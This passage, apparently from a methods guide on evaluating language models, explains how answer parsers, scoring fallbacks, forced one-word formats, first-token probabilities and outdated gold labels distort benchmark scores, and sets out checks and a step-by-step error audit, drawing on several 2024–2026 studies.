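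Terse replies seemed to make some models much better at MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, but they also raised the parse rate, the share of replies in which the parser finds an answer. Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy rose by 35.4 points, from 36.5 to 71.9 percent, while its parse rate rose by 38.7 points, from 49.2 to 87.9 percent. GPT-4o gained 13.9 points in accuracy and 16.8 in parse rate, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 3.7 and 14.1.

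Assuming the parser read correctly whenever it found an answer, Gemma's accuracy with full sentences was between 36.5 percent, if all of the unreadable replies were wrong, and 36.5 + 50.8 = 87.3 percent, if all of them were right. The same reasoning puts its accuracy with terse replies between 71.9 and 84.0 percent. The second range lies entirely inside the first, so the two scores don't show whether terse replies helped Gemma, harmed it, or made no difference.

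Both prompts asked for a last line that began with "Answer:", and both limited the reply's length (400 tokens for replies in full sentences, 300 for terse replies). Some longer replies may have reached the limit before that last line, and a better parser would not have helped with those because they contained no final answer.

In response, Adeyemi and colleagues report an accuracy improvement from compression only when the parse rate without compression was at least 95 percent. Forty-five of the 80 combinations of model, question set and condition fell below this threshold.

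In the most extreme case, removing words from the questions seemed to raise Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 1.0 to 6.0 percent. The ordinary prompt asked for no particular answer format, and the parser found an answer in only 3.7 percent of the replies to the full questions. With a prompt that asked for reasoning and a final "Answer:" line, Sonnet scored 88.2 percent on the same full questions.

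Parsing doesn't explain every odd result in the study. Qwen3.5-9B scored below chance on three of the multiple-choice tests even with full-sentence replies. Adeyemi and colleagues state that their parse rates don't account for these scores.

The same problem can make training look more effective than it was. Developers sometimes train a model by rewarding correct answers to math problems, then test it on other subjects to see whether the improvement carries over. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared models before and after such training. On 500 science questions, one model's score rose by 30.6 points when the parser read only answers inside a box, a formatting command common in mathematics. When the parser also accepted answers stated in the text, the gain from the same replies was 9.8 points. Before training, the model had often written something like "The correct answer is B"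 without a box.

When Lyu used the second parser, the average gain fell from 22.5 to 4.0 points across three multiple-choice tests and four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. About 82 percent of the reported gain therefore came from a change of format. LLM judges that read a sample of the replies, without seeing the correct answers or the models' names, put the share at 77 percent. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained by a different method, however, almost none of the gain came from format.

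### When the model answers a different question

A low score can mislead in the opposite direction, even when the parser works. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) told ten open models "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?", with the options "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The correct answer is "yes" whether or not X is true. Across four expressions of belief, such as "I think" and "I am certain", the models answered correctly 86.2 percent of the time when X was true and 48.3 percent when it was false.

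Many of the models checked whether X was true instead of whether the person believed it, which can look like a failure to grasp that a person can believe something false. In one reply, Gemma 3 12B pointed out errors in a statement about the First Crusade and answered "no", which would have been reasonable if the user had asked whether the statement was true. An LLM judge sorted 9,000 replies by their reasoning and found fact-checking in 42.9 percent. When X was false, replies that checked the facts were right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the other replies.

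The researchers then added a reminder that the task was to answer the question about the user's belief, not to check facts. Average accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3 to 80.7 percent. For Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, with "yes" as the first option, it rose from 33 to 96 percent. An instruction to check the facts first lowered the average to 37.2 percent. These changes are stronger evidence of confusion about the task than the sorting of replies, because statements that invite fact-checking might also be harder for other reasons. But the models still got about a fifth of the false statements wrong after the reminder, so this confusion may not explain every error.

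The parser failed on fewer than 2 percent of replies for every model and verb, so parsing was not the problem here. The models did answer "no", and a human reader would have recorded the same answer. Extraction-based accuracy and semantic agreement would both be low and nearly equal. The mistake would be in the tester's interpretation of those scores. A true/false test of whether a document supports a claim has the same weakness, because a model may instead judge whether the claim is true in general.

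### Checks and what they detect

Some checks need only the stored replies and the scoring program. The table applies them to three invented models on the test in which 80 percent of claims are true. The first two models never commit to a verdict. For the first, the parser records "true" when it finds no verdict, and for the second, the keyword rule described earlier scores the replies. The third model gives a clear verdict on every claim and is right on 70 percent of the true claims and 70 percent of the false ones. Its parser reads every verdict correctly and records "none" when there isn't one.

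| Measure (%) | No verdicts, fallback "true" | No verdicts, keyword rule | Clear verdicts, 70% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Accuracy on true claims | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Accuracy on false claims | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Accuracy with shuffled replies | 80 | 57 | 57 |
| Accuracy with empty replies | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Replies that give a verdict | 0 | 0 | 100 |

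Measuring accuracy separately on true and false claims reveals both the fallback in the first column and a model's tendency to agree with claims whether or not they are true. When Bashlovkina and colleagues replaced their neutral question with "Explain why", followed by the claim, the medium-sized PaLM-2 agreed with 97 percent of the true claims, up from 67 percent, but also with more than 80 percent of the false ones.

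To shuffle the replies, the tester gives each claim a reply that the model wrote for some other claim, and scores the test again. Let π be the share of claims that are true and r the share of replies that the program labels "true", with all the others labeled "false". Over many shuffles, the average accuracy is

πr + (1 − π)(1 − r)

If the real score is no higher than the shuffled score, matching replies to claims added nothing to it. For the smallest PaLM-2 model, the formula gives 84.8 percent, and its plain accuracy was about 85.1. A tester should shuffle many times, since a single shuffle can score high or low by luck. Namjoo and colleagues similarly swapped the labels "correct" and "incorrect" at random within pairs of answers 10,000 times. In their cleaned set, only about 5 percent of the swaps separated the answers as well as the real labels did, so a faint cue probably remained.

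Shuffling can't distinguish the second column from the third. In both, the replies carry information about the claims, and shuffling the replies lowers the score to 57 percent.

Scoring empty replies tests the scoring program separately from the model. A blank reply asserts nothing, so any points it earns come from the scorer's fallback. This check would have caught the problem in MMAD's scorer, which marked 72 percent of a sample of unreadable replies correct when only 23 percent committed to an option. Blank replies also occur in practice. Adeyemi and colleagues had to exclude the model Kimi-K2.6 because, when told to be terse, it used up the whole length limit on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text on 99 to 100 percent of the questions. Human raters can also mistake blank replies for answers. When four calls to a model failed in Sadi and colleagues' study, the raters marked the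 blank replies as lacking a safety warning, and the researchers later removed them as missing data.

A program that passes the empty-reply check can still give points to text without a verdict, so it helps to add a few fixed replies such as "I cannot confirm this." Using the prompt itself as a test reply shows whether the parser finds a verdict in a repeated question. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which had models rate gains and losses, checked for a similar problem by flagging ratings that only repeated the amount in the question.

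Pairing each claim with its negation requires new replies from the model. The negation of "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is "Lightning sometimes strikes the same place twice". "Lightning always strikes the same place twice" would not work, because it is also false. The tester gives credit for a pair only if the program marks both replies correct. A model that always answers "true" gets half of the claims right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the pairs.

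Pairs also help show whether cautious wording reflects knowledge. If a model writes "no evidence" in reply to both versions of the lightning claim, it is probably reacting to the topic. If it does so only for the false version, and this holds across many pairs, that is stronger evidence of knowledge. The negative word in the claims should appear in true versions about as often as in false ones, or the model could use it as a cue.

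A failed pair is harder to interpret, because models do make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" On average, the models repeated their original answer, such as "Madrid", in 37 to 71 percent of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40 percent. These rates may not carry over to true/false claims, because the questions were open and a model might take such an odd one for a typing error.

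The choice of answer word can also affect the score. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) tested models with reversed codes, such as "No" meaning an answer was correct. With that code, Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts scored 0.479 against the benchmark's labels, where 1 is perfect, but they scored 0.754 when the digit 0 meant correct. A model may therefore judge a claim correctly and still fail the pair because it handles "no" badly. Someone has to read the failed pairs to find out whether the model or the parser caused the error.

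A tester who compares two models or two prompts should report the parse rates next to the scores. If unreadable replies count as wrong, a parse rate of 95 percent can hide up to 5 points of correct answers, so even under Adeyemi and colleagues' rule, a gain of 3 points could come from parsing errors alone. Lyu used a looser rule, which required an answer in at least half of each model's replies and parse rates within 20 points of each other. That rule suited a study of large gains but would be too loose for comparing two models a few points apart.

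Getting more replies in a valid format doesn't always mean getting more correct answers. In *The Format Tax* (2026), software that restricted what the models could write raised the share of replies in a valid format from 55.7 to 92.2 percent. Accuracy, counted without regard to format, fell slightly, from 57.3 to 55.7 percent. Scoring with a strict parser would probably have shown a large improvement. When parse rates differ, the replies should therefore be rescored with a method that reads both formats, as Lyu did, before any conclusion is drawn about the models.

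## Would forcing a one-word answer remove the problem?

A tester can avoid reading free text by telling the model to reply with one word, by using software that prevents it from writing anything else, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false" without having it write an answer. All three methods reduce parsing errors, but they can change the model's answer.

| Method | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
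|---|---|---|
| Instruction to reply with one word | Most of the wording around the verdict | The model may ignore the instruction, or answer worse without written reasoning |
| Restricted output | Replies the parser can't read | The model has to choose a label even if it would have declined |
| Comparison of probabilities | Parsing, since there is no reply | The label may come from words the model was very unlikely to write |

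### What a format instruction gains and costs

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, gave multiple-choice questions to eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using four prompts. The first specified no format, the second asked for reasoning followed by "Answer:" and a letter, the third asked for only the answer line, and the fourth showed five solved examples.

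They then identified each model's answers with a parser that tried 18 patterns, with the probabilities of the option letters after "Answer:", and with two versions of xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. Four people also read 1,000 replies to questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, and recorded either a letter or "no valid answer" for each, without seeing the gold label or the model's name. The table shows each method's agreement with the human readings (Cohen's kappa), and the last row shows the human readers' agreement with each other.

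| Method | No format | Reasoning first | Answer line only | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0.907 | 0.843 | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| Probabilities of the letters | 0.747 | not possible | 0.941 | 0.904 |
| xFinder (8 billion parameters) | 0.958 | 0.897 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| xFinder (0.5 billion parameters) | 0.948 | 0.903 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| Human readers | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

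An ordinary parser did almost as well as a person when models gave only an answer line, but even the trained extractors did much worse than a person when models reasoned first. Asking for only an answer line also reduced the number of replies with no valid answer to 5 of 250, from 16 of 250 with no format instruction and 29 of 250 with reasoning. The most common faults were conflicting answers and replies cut off at the 512-token limit.

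The instruction lowers accuracy. The scores here are averages of the eight models' individual scores on MMLU-Redux.

| Method | No format (%) | Reasoning first (%) | Answer line only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 57.8 | 57.6 | 57.7 |
| xFinder | 59.7 | 60.3 | 57.9 |

A tester who used only the parser would conclude that the prompt made no difference. According to xFinder, free text helped the models by about 2 points, but the parser misread or missed enough answers to hide that gain. The gap between no format and an answer line was larger in science and mathematics (2.5 points), while scores in the humanities were similar across prompts. A true/false test of common misconceptions mostly calls for recall, so requiring a one-word reply may lower scores only slightly. It would probably lower them more on claims that require a calculation.

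### Extractors that answer the question themselves

Some of xFinder's extra points may be undeserved. When it disagreed with the human readers, it had usually extracted a letter from a reply in which they found no valid answer. In one such reply, a model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded, "Answer: B. Africa". In others, models called several options correct in turn.

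Molfese and colleagues used another language model to build 1,000 contradictory replies and 1,000 replies with several answers, then checked them by hand. The larger xFinder recognized only 1.9 percent of the contradictory replies and 10.9 percent of the others as invalid. The smaller one recognized less than 1 percent of either kind. A tester could reasonably treat the last line of a contradictory reply as its answer, but couldn't justify picking one answer from a reply that endorses every option.

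The researchers also gave xFinder texts that listed the options and stated that one was correct without identifying it. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the larger version returned a letter for 67.6 percent of these texts, and 82.3 percent of those letters were correct. It had evidently solved the questions itself, so about 56 percent of the texts would have earned a point for an answer they didn't contain. The smaller version returned a letter for 42.4 percent, but only 27.2 percent of those were correct, about what guessing would give. A more capable extractor can give more texts credit for answers they don't contain.

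Replies with reasoning lacked a valid answer much more often than replies with an answer line, so undeserved credit could explain some of the 2.4-point advantage for reasoning. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Qwen2.5-7B also scored higher with reasoning (75.2 percent) than with an answer line (72.1 percent) under the parser, which can't solve questions.

### Restricting what the model can write

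Software can enforce a format by setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scaling up the rest until they sum to 1. If only "true" and "false" are allowed, and each is a single token, then

P(true | restricted) = P(true) / [P(true) + P(false)]

In the earlier example, the model assigns 0.03 to "true", 0.02 to "false", and 0.95 to openings such as "It depends". Restricting the answer to "true" or "false" raises the probability of "true" to 0.03 / 0.05 = 60 percent. If the software picks the most probable token, it writes "true" every time, the same label that likelihood scoring would record.

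Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that such a restriction can't lower expected accuracy if the correct answer is allowed and the prompt and any prior reasoning stay the same. This is because the restriction divides the correct answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. In the example, expected accuracy rises from 3 to 60 percent if the claim is true, and from 2 to 40 percent if it is false.

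However, the proof counts every reply in the wrong format as incorrect, so it applies to extraction-based accuracy. In the example, the model gains most of its points on replies that would otherwise have contained no verdict. The guarantee also fails to hold when the allowed answers exclude the right one, for instance when a claim is too vague to be true or false.

A restriction can lower accuracy more if it leaves no room for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems and required it to answer through a function call, which fills in fields for another program. The model wrote no reasoning before the call, and its accuracy fell to 10 percent.

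Researchers disagree about whether asking for a format or enforcing it lowers accuracy more. In *The Format Tax*, asking six open models for a structured format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Verma found the larger loss from enforcement. Across three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +5.7 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. These replies were more complex than a single word, so the results may not apply to true/false tests.

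One remedy is to let the model reason freely and restrict only the final label. *The Format Tax* reports that separating reasoning from formatting in this way recovered most of the lost accuracy. Most of the recent closed models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked to answer in a particular format.

### Scoring the first token

The option letter a model rates most probable can often differ from the answer it writes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) told six chat models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, then compared the most probable option letter at the first token with the answer in the full reply. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed on 51.4 percent of questions, and accuracy was 34.9 percent by the first token and 41.0 percent by the full reply. The two differed on 13.2 percent of questions for the 70-billion-parameter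 version and 9.0 percent for Mixtral.

First-token scoring also hid refusals. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, but first-token scoring still recorded a letter for each. An example in the prompt could also distort the scores. When the researchers showed Llama2-70b-Chat a sample answer of "C" and then asked it survey questions, first-token scoring recorded "C" about 85 percent of the time, while the written answers were more evenly spread.

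*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token and the written answer disagreed in 10.2 percent of cases for Mistral-7B and 56.8 percent for Gemma-7B, the lowest and highest rates reported. Gemma scored 50.8 percent by its text and 30.2 percent by its first token. It usually began with "Answer:", so the researchers also tried reading its third token. Gemma's written answers were still more stable than its third-token answers when the researchers reordered the options or added typing errors. Mistral, which usually started with the letter, was about equally stable under both methods.

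Those models are now old, but newer ones can show the same problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* that Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token on MMLU was a valid option letter on only 9.5 percent of questions. When they began the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", a technique called prefilling, the figure rose to 99.3 percent. Prefilling worked less well for Phi-4, which went from 10.7 to 41.2 percent. Asking the model in the prompt to answer only with one of the options was less reliable. It raised Gemma-2-9B's first-token accuracy from 33.9 to 70.2 percent but lowered Mistral-Nemo's from 65.1 to 58.1 percent.

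In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) prefilled "Answer:" for 13 versions of open models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They used four datasets, one of which was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The letter a model wrote matched its most probable letter in at least 98.5 percent of cases for nearly every model and dataset. The exceptions were two base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions and sometimes wrote no letter.

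So prefilling can nearly eliminate the mismatch, at least in small open models. But in this comparison both the probabilities and the written letter come after "Answer:", so their agreement doesn't show whether the model would have refused or qualified its answer without the prefill.

The probabilities can also mislead because the model is answering a different question. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined lm-polygraph, a library that estimates a model's confidence by asking whether a proposed answer is true and reading the probability of "True". Its prompt quoted the original MMLU question along with the instruction to answer with a letter, and three Qwen3 models usually began to answer that question instead. "True" and "False" together typically had a probability of about one in ten billion or less, and the confidence scores separated right answers from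 wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.503). Comparing "True" only with "False" raised the AUROC to 0.660, so even these tiny probabilities contained some information.

Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers and checking what the model writes without restrictions. If the total is usually below one half, the model is more likely to start with something else. This check wouldn't catch a tendency to favor one permitted answer, such as Llama's toward "A" on OmniMedVQA.

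The check also requires the probabilities, which many companies don't provide. *MORABLES* (2025) could get the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4o, but no probabilities from Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it tested.

### The words that stand for true and false

Even when a model follows the format, the choice of label words can affect its verdicts. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* asked four models whether proposed answers to questions were correct and varied the words for "correct" and "incorrect".

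| Word for "correct" / "incorrect" | AUROC of the verdicts |
|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.794 |
| Yes / No | 0.788 |
| True / False | 0.779 |
| 0 / 1 | 0.769 |
| A / B | 0.744 |
| B / A | 0.726 |
| No / Yes | 0.617 |
| False / True | 0.593 |

These figures measure how well the strength of a model's preference for the word for "correct" separates correct answers from incorrect ones, not the model's accuracy. A model that favored "Yes" for every answer could still have a high AUROC if it favored "Yes" more strongly for the correct ones. The table therefore doesn't show how many points a model would lose on an ordinary test that used a different pair of words.

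It does show that reversing the usual meaning of "yes" or "true" does far more harm than reversing two digits or letters. The effect varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B did badly when "No" meant correct, but Qwen2.5-14B still reached 0.802. Asking whether the answer was incorrect also caused trouble, with an average of 0.665.

The models' internal states suggest that they could still judge the answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier on those states and removed the part that varied with the wording of the instructions. The classifier scored 0.78 to 0.81 under all three reversed codes. Testers can avoid most of the trouble by asking whether a claim is true rather than whether it is false, and by giving "true" and "false" their ordinary meanings.

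### When a forced label is acceptable

A one-word answer is easy to read, but it can hide doubt, a refusal, or a rejected premise. Given the claim "Einstein's second Nobel Prize was for relativity," a model might reply that Einstein won only one Nobel Prize, or that the second one was for something else. If the tester allows only one word, both replies become "false" and earn the same point, which hides the mistake in the second.

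Forcing a label can also raise the score without any gain in knowledge, as a random fallback can. But the guess now comes from the model instead of the scoring program, so auditing the parser would reveal no error. A forced choice also doesn't necessarily improve the verdicts, as DeVerna and colleagues found with ChatGPT and news headlines.

A forced label is acceptable when the model will face the same restriction in use, for example in software that must either publish or block a claim. It is also reasonable for comparing models on clear, settled claims, if the tester first collects free replies from each model to a sample of those claims. Nearly all of the replies should commit to an answer, and each model's forced labels should match its replies.

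Forcing a one-word answer is a poor choice for studying what users would read, how often a model declines to answer, or how it handles vague claims. A third label, such as "can't tell", keeps some of that information but doesn't distinguish ignorance from a refusal or a faulty premise, so the tester needs the full reply for these purposes.

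## How is an error audit carried out?

In an error audit, at least one careful reader reviews individual scored replies and records whether each score is right and, if not, why. The audit requires the stored replies and written rules for what to record. The steps follow a fixed order so that the reader doesn't see the score or the gold label too early.

### Preparing and reading the sample

The test program should save every reply word for word, including empty and unreadable ones, along with the prompt, the extracted answer, and the reason the reply ended (a length limit, for example). Some faults come to light only after the test, and the tester can then rescore the saved replies without running the models again. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, which had models rate how gains and losses would feel, kept every reply from which its parser had taken a value, but not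 the replies it couldn't use. As a result, 33 ratings and 39 choices are missing from the main data, and nobody can check whether the parser or the call to the model failed for each one.

The tester then draws a random sample of each model's replies, including some that the program scored correct and some that it scored wrong. Replies scored by a fallback should form a separate group, because they often receive points they didn't earn. The tester also needs to record how many replies each group contains in the full test. If the sample includes 50 of 900 replies scored correct and 50 of 100 scored wrong, each mistake found in the first group represents 18 replies, and each mistake in the second represents only 2.

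Before anyone reads the sample, the tester removes the gold label, the extracted answer, the score and the model's name. The claim stays, because a reply such as "Yes, that's right" can't be interpreted without it. The reader labels each reply "true", "false", "no answer" or "contradictory" and copies out the words that decided the label. A second person should read at least part of the sample independently. The tester should also check the labels against the written rules, because two readers can make the same mistake, as Sadi and colleagues found when they had to recode 247 labels.

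The tester brings back the extracted answer and the gold label only after the readers have finished. If the extracted answer and the committed answer both match the gold label, the reply was correctly scored as right. The tester then assigns a cause of error to every other reply.

### Assigning a cause

The tester asks the following questions in order and stops at the first "yes", so each reply gets exactly one cause.

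| Step | Question | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the call fail, so that no reply came back? | Failed call |
| 2 | Did the reply hit a length limit before it gave a verdict? | Truncation |
| 3 | Does the finished reply assert neither label, or both? | No commitment |
| 4 | Does the reply give its verdict with the word "true" or "false", while the extracted answer is something else? | Parser misread |
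| 5 | Does the reply give its verdict in other words, while the extracted answer is something else? | Equivalent wording rejected |
| 6 | Is the gold label wrong, or the claim too vague to have one? | Wrong or ambiguous gold label |
| 7 | Did the reply assert the wrong label? | Model error |

Steps 4 and 5 both describe faults in the scoring program, but they need different fixes. A parser that misreads "not true" needs a better rule, while one that doesn't recognize "this is a myth" needs a longer list of accepted phrases or an LLM judge.

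The next table applies the sequence to three invented replies. The parser takes the last "true" or "false" in the reply. If it finds neither, the fallback records "false". The third claim was true for a few months in 2023, when its gold label was assigned, but became false when astronomers confirmed dozens of new moons of Saturn.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Lightning never strikes the same place twice." | "Lightning never strikes the same place twice." | "Jupiter has more known moons than any other planet." |
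| Gold label | false | false | true |
| Reply | "False, although many people think it is true." | "I know of no good evidence either way." | "False. Saturn has more." |
| Committed answer | false | none | false |
| Extracted answer | true | false | false |
| Cause | Parser misread | No commitment | Wrong gold label |
| Effect on the score | Under-credit | Over-credit | None until the label changes |

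Reply A is complete and commits to "false", so the tester continues to step 4. The sequence stops there because the parser took "true" from the end of the sentence instead of the stated verdict. Reply B stops at step 3 because it asserts neither label. It still earned a point because the fallback happened to match the gold label. Reply C passes the first five steps because the model gave a clear verdict and the parser read it correctly. At step 6, the tester finds that the gold label is based on older astronomy than the model's answer. Without this check, the audit would count the reply as a model error.

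The table needs its last row because a cause doesn't show whether a reply gained or lost a point. If the program's fallback recorded "none", the cause for reply B would still be "no commitment", but the reply would not be over-credited.

If a tester stops at the first "yes", a reply with two problems is counted under only one of them. For example, if the parser misreads a reply to a claim whose gold label is also wrong, the audit records only the parsing error. The tester should therefore check the gold label of every claim in the sample, including claims on which the model scored a point.

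Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on the 142 questions about Australian clinical rules in *AusClinBench* and later found an outdated gold answer. It came from a 2017 article on preventing the return of rheumatic fever, but the rule had changed in the national guideline in 2020. Nineteen models were marked wrong for giving the current rule, and eight were marked right for giving the old one. Epstein corrected the answer and rescored the stored replies to the plain question without rerunning any models.

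Someone has to look up the claim to find such errors, because two shortcuts are unreliable. Epstein's software downloaded each source again and checked that it still contained the sentence behind the gold answer. This didn't catch the outdated rule, probably because the old article hadn't changed. A majority vote among the models would have caught it, but on a billing question in the same test, eight of nine models agreed on an answer that contradicted the official source.

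### Why the sample must include replies scored correct

Many testers review only the replies that the program scored wrong, because they expect to find the parser's mistakes there. In the earlier example of 100 replies, the program scored 72 correct and 28 wrong. A reviewer who reads only the 28 will find the 4 that asserted the gold label and raise the score from 72 to 76 percent. But semantic agreement is 62 percent, so the review increases the error from 10 points to 14. The remaining error comes from 14 replies that were wrongly scored correct, which the reviewer never read. A random sample of 20 of the 72 replies scored correct would contain about four of them.

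In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) studied a method of steering a model by changing its internal activity while it writes. To check that the steering did no damage, Deng used 50 GSM8K math problems, marked the answers with a script, and then reviewed every answer the script had marked wrong. This review raised the number of correct answers from 40 to 46 without steering and from 44 to 49 with the full method.

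The omission probably matters less for math problems than it would for true/false claims. A script that extracts the wrong number from a reply will seldom match the right answer by chance. Chance matches are far more common when there are only two labels, so in a true/false test the replies scored correct may be the more important half of the sample.

An auditor can reasonably read only the replies scored wrong to check whether those errors are real, but this won't show how many errors the program missed in the other replies.

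### Audits that found few parsing errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) needed to answer that question in *The Alignment Paradox*, where they compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and match people's preferences. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers to factual questions where the answer's tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. After training, the models made 10 to 35 times as many. If the program had been rejecting correct answers, some of this increase might not have been real.

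The researchers drew 500 confident errors at random, 100 from each of five model families. Two annotators with graduate training in language processing sorted the errors independently, with an agreement of κ = 0.942.

| What the annotators found | Replies |
|---|---|
| Genuine factual error | 493 |
| Answer more or less specific than the gold answer | 3 |
| Correct name missing from the list of accepted names | 2 |
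| Parser cut the answer short or kept an extra word | 2 |

In one borderline case, a model gave Winston Churchill's birthplace as Woodstock, while the reference answer was Blenheim Palace, next to that town. Even if all seven borderline replies were correct, the number of confident errors would fall by only 1.4 percent. If the whole correction applied to the trained model, a tenfold increase in confident errors would still be 9.9-fold.

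The annotators didn't know which model had written a reply, but they saw the gold answer, the extracted answer and the model's confidence. Seeing these may have swayed them on unclear replies. It is very unlikely to have affected their judgment of most of the errors, which were clear, such as naming Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*.

The test format helps explain why there were so few parsing errors. The model was instructed to give only a name. The program removed introductions such as "Sure, the answer is" and accepted every alternative name listed in Wikidata, a public database.

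*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* reports a larger check with a similar result. The researchers sent the same questions to models through both the companies' programming interfaces and their chat websites. One researcher then took the lowest-scoring run for each combination of model, test and route, and read every reply that the scoring program had marked wrong or could not read. For one test with free-form answers, the researcher instead read a random sample of 100 graded replies.

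The reviewer agreed with the program on 1,263 of 1,280 replies, or 98.7 percent. Ten of the 17 disagreements came from the 253 replies to a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where agreement was 96.0 percent. None came from the 335 replies to the school science, math and pronoun questions. The disagreements aren't broken down by cause, but one possible cause to check is that the TruthfulQA prompts labeled options with letters up to K, while the extractor accepted letters only up to I.

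Almost all of the 1,280 replies had been scored wrong or unreadable, so it is easy to mistake these percentages for error rates across all replies. If the TruthfulQA review covered all seven models on both routes, those runs contained 14 × 154 = 2,156 replies, and ten misreadings would have lowered the average score by at most half a percentage point. The difference between the two routes on TruthfulQA was about 3.5 points, too large for parsing errors of this kind to explain. They could still distort an individual result, since ten misreadings in a single run of 154 replies would lower that model's score by as much as 6.5 points.

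The review also barely checks for over-credit, where a reply is wrongly scored correct, because only the random sample of 100 could include replies scored correct. The reviewer worked alone and could see both the gold answer and the extracted answer.

*LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) used a better sample but a weaker checker, GPT-4o. The study used GPT-4o to extract answers to logic problems, then sampled 100 replies, balanced across problem types and including both correct and incorrect ones. GPT-4o also judged whether each extraction was faithful to the reply, and flagged five. A person read those five and ten of the others. Of the five flagged, one was a clear extraction error, in which the model had revised part of its answer midway and the extractor had kept the old version. In another, the extractor had copied a faulty formula without repairing it. The other three replies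 contradicted themselves.

Rabern and colleagues estimate that extraction is 98 to 99 percent accurate. However, a model that misreads a reply may misread it the same way when it checks its own work. A human read only 15 of the 100 replies, so the other 85 could contain a few more errors.

A high rate of successful extraction is weaker evidence than any of these audits. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports a 98.7 percent success rate for a parser developed by studying more than 5,000 replies. Such a rate supports a score only if "success" means extracting the answer the reply gives, rather than just any answer. It is also more convincing when measured on replies that the developers did not use to write the parser's rules.

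### Audits that changed the results

Epstein's study shows how a scoring fault can be mistaken for a weakness in reasoning. Each model answered every question twice, first without the text of the relevant rule and then with it. If a model was wrong the first time and right the second, Epstein called it a recall failure. If it was wrong both times, Epstein called it a reasoning failure, because the model appeared to have misunderstood the rule even when given the text.

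An early version of the test found 168 reasoning failures among 3,042 pairs of answers. Epstein inspected the questions behind most of these failures and found that many of the answers were correct. The program had rejected them because it required an exact match. For example, it rejected "the entire limb" because the gold answer was "entire_limb", and it rejected a range of numbers because the model wrote it with a longer dash.

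Epstein then replaced free-text answers with a list of options on nine questions and had every model answer them again. Reasoning failures on those questions fell from 107 to 16. The other questions still had 61 failures, so the total dropped from 168 to 77. Every model's score on the plain questions rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points.

The drop cannot all be attributed to rejected wording, because choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer. On one question, the share of models that answered correctly without the rule went from 0 to 96 percent. They may have already known the answer, or they may have recognized it in the list. A program that ignored capital letters, underscores, kinds of dash and articles such as "the" would have rescued 25 of the 107 pairs, so at least that many were a matter of wording. Most of the others differed from the gold answer by a paraphrase, which only a reader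 can judge. Reading the two original replies in each pair would have separated the two explanations, because the task would have stayed the same.

Some failures remained after the change. One question was about a rule that applied "unless there are exceptional circumstances". Even when given the rule, 13 of the 28 models chose the option that there were no exceptions. Their answers matched that option exactly, so the parser could not have caused these errors.

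Across six of Deng's eight runs, the script marked 52 answers wrong, but most of these were parsing errors. The review found that 35 were correct answers in a format the script didn't recognize, because it looked for three formats and the model often used others. In another 9, the model had run out of tokens, and only 8 were errors in computation. In the other two runs, which changed or left out essential parts of the method, the model's reasoning collapsed and 48 of the 50 answers in each were wrong.

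The script missed between 3 and 8 correct answers in each of the six runs. Deng steered the model toward accountability in one run and toward a minimal style in another. The script counted 40 correct answers in the accountability run and 43 in the minimal-style run, and the review raised these counts to 48 and 46. This reversed the order of the two runs, though with so few problems neither order means much.

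The affect study found a parsing error that was rare overall but occurred with only one model. The parser took the last number in a reply as the rating, which works for "I would say 25". Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so the parser recorded a number from the explanation, such as an amount of money or the end of the rating scale. In some cases this turned a positive rating into a negative one.

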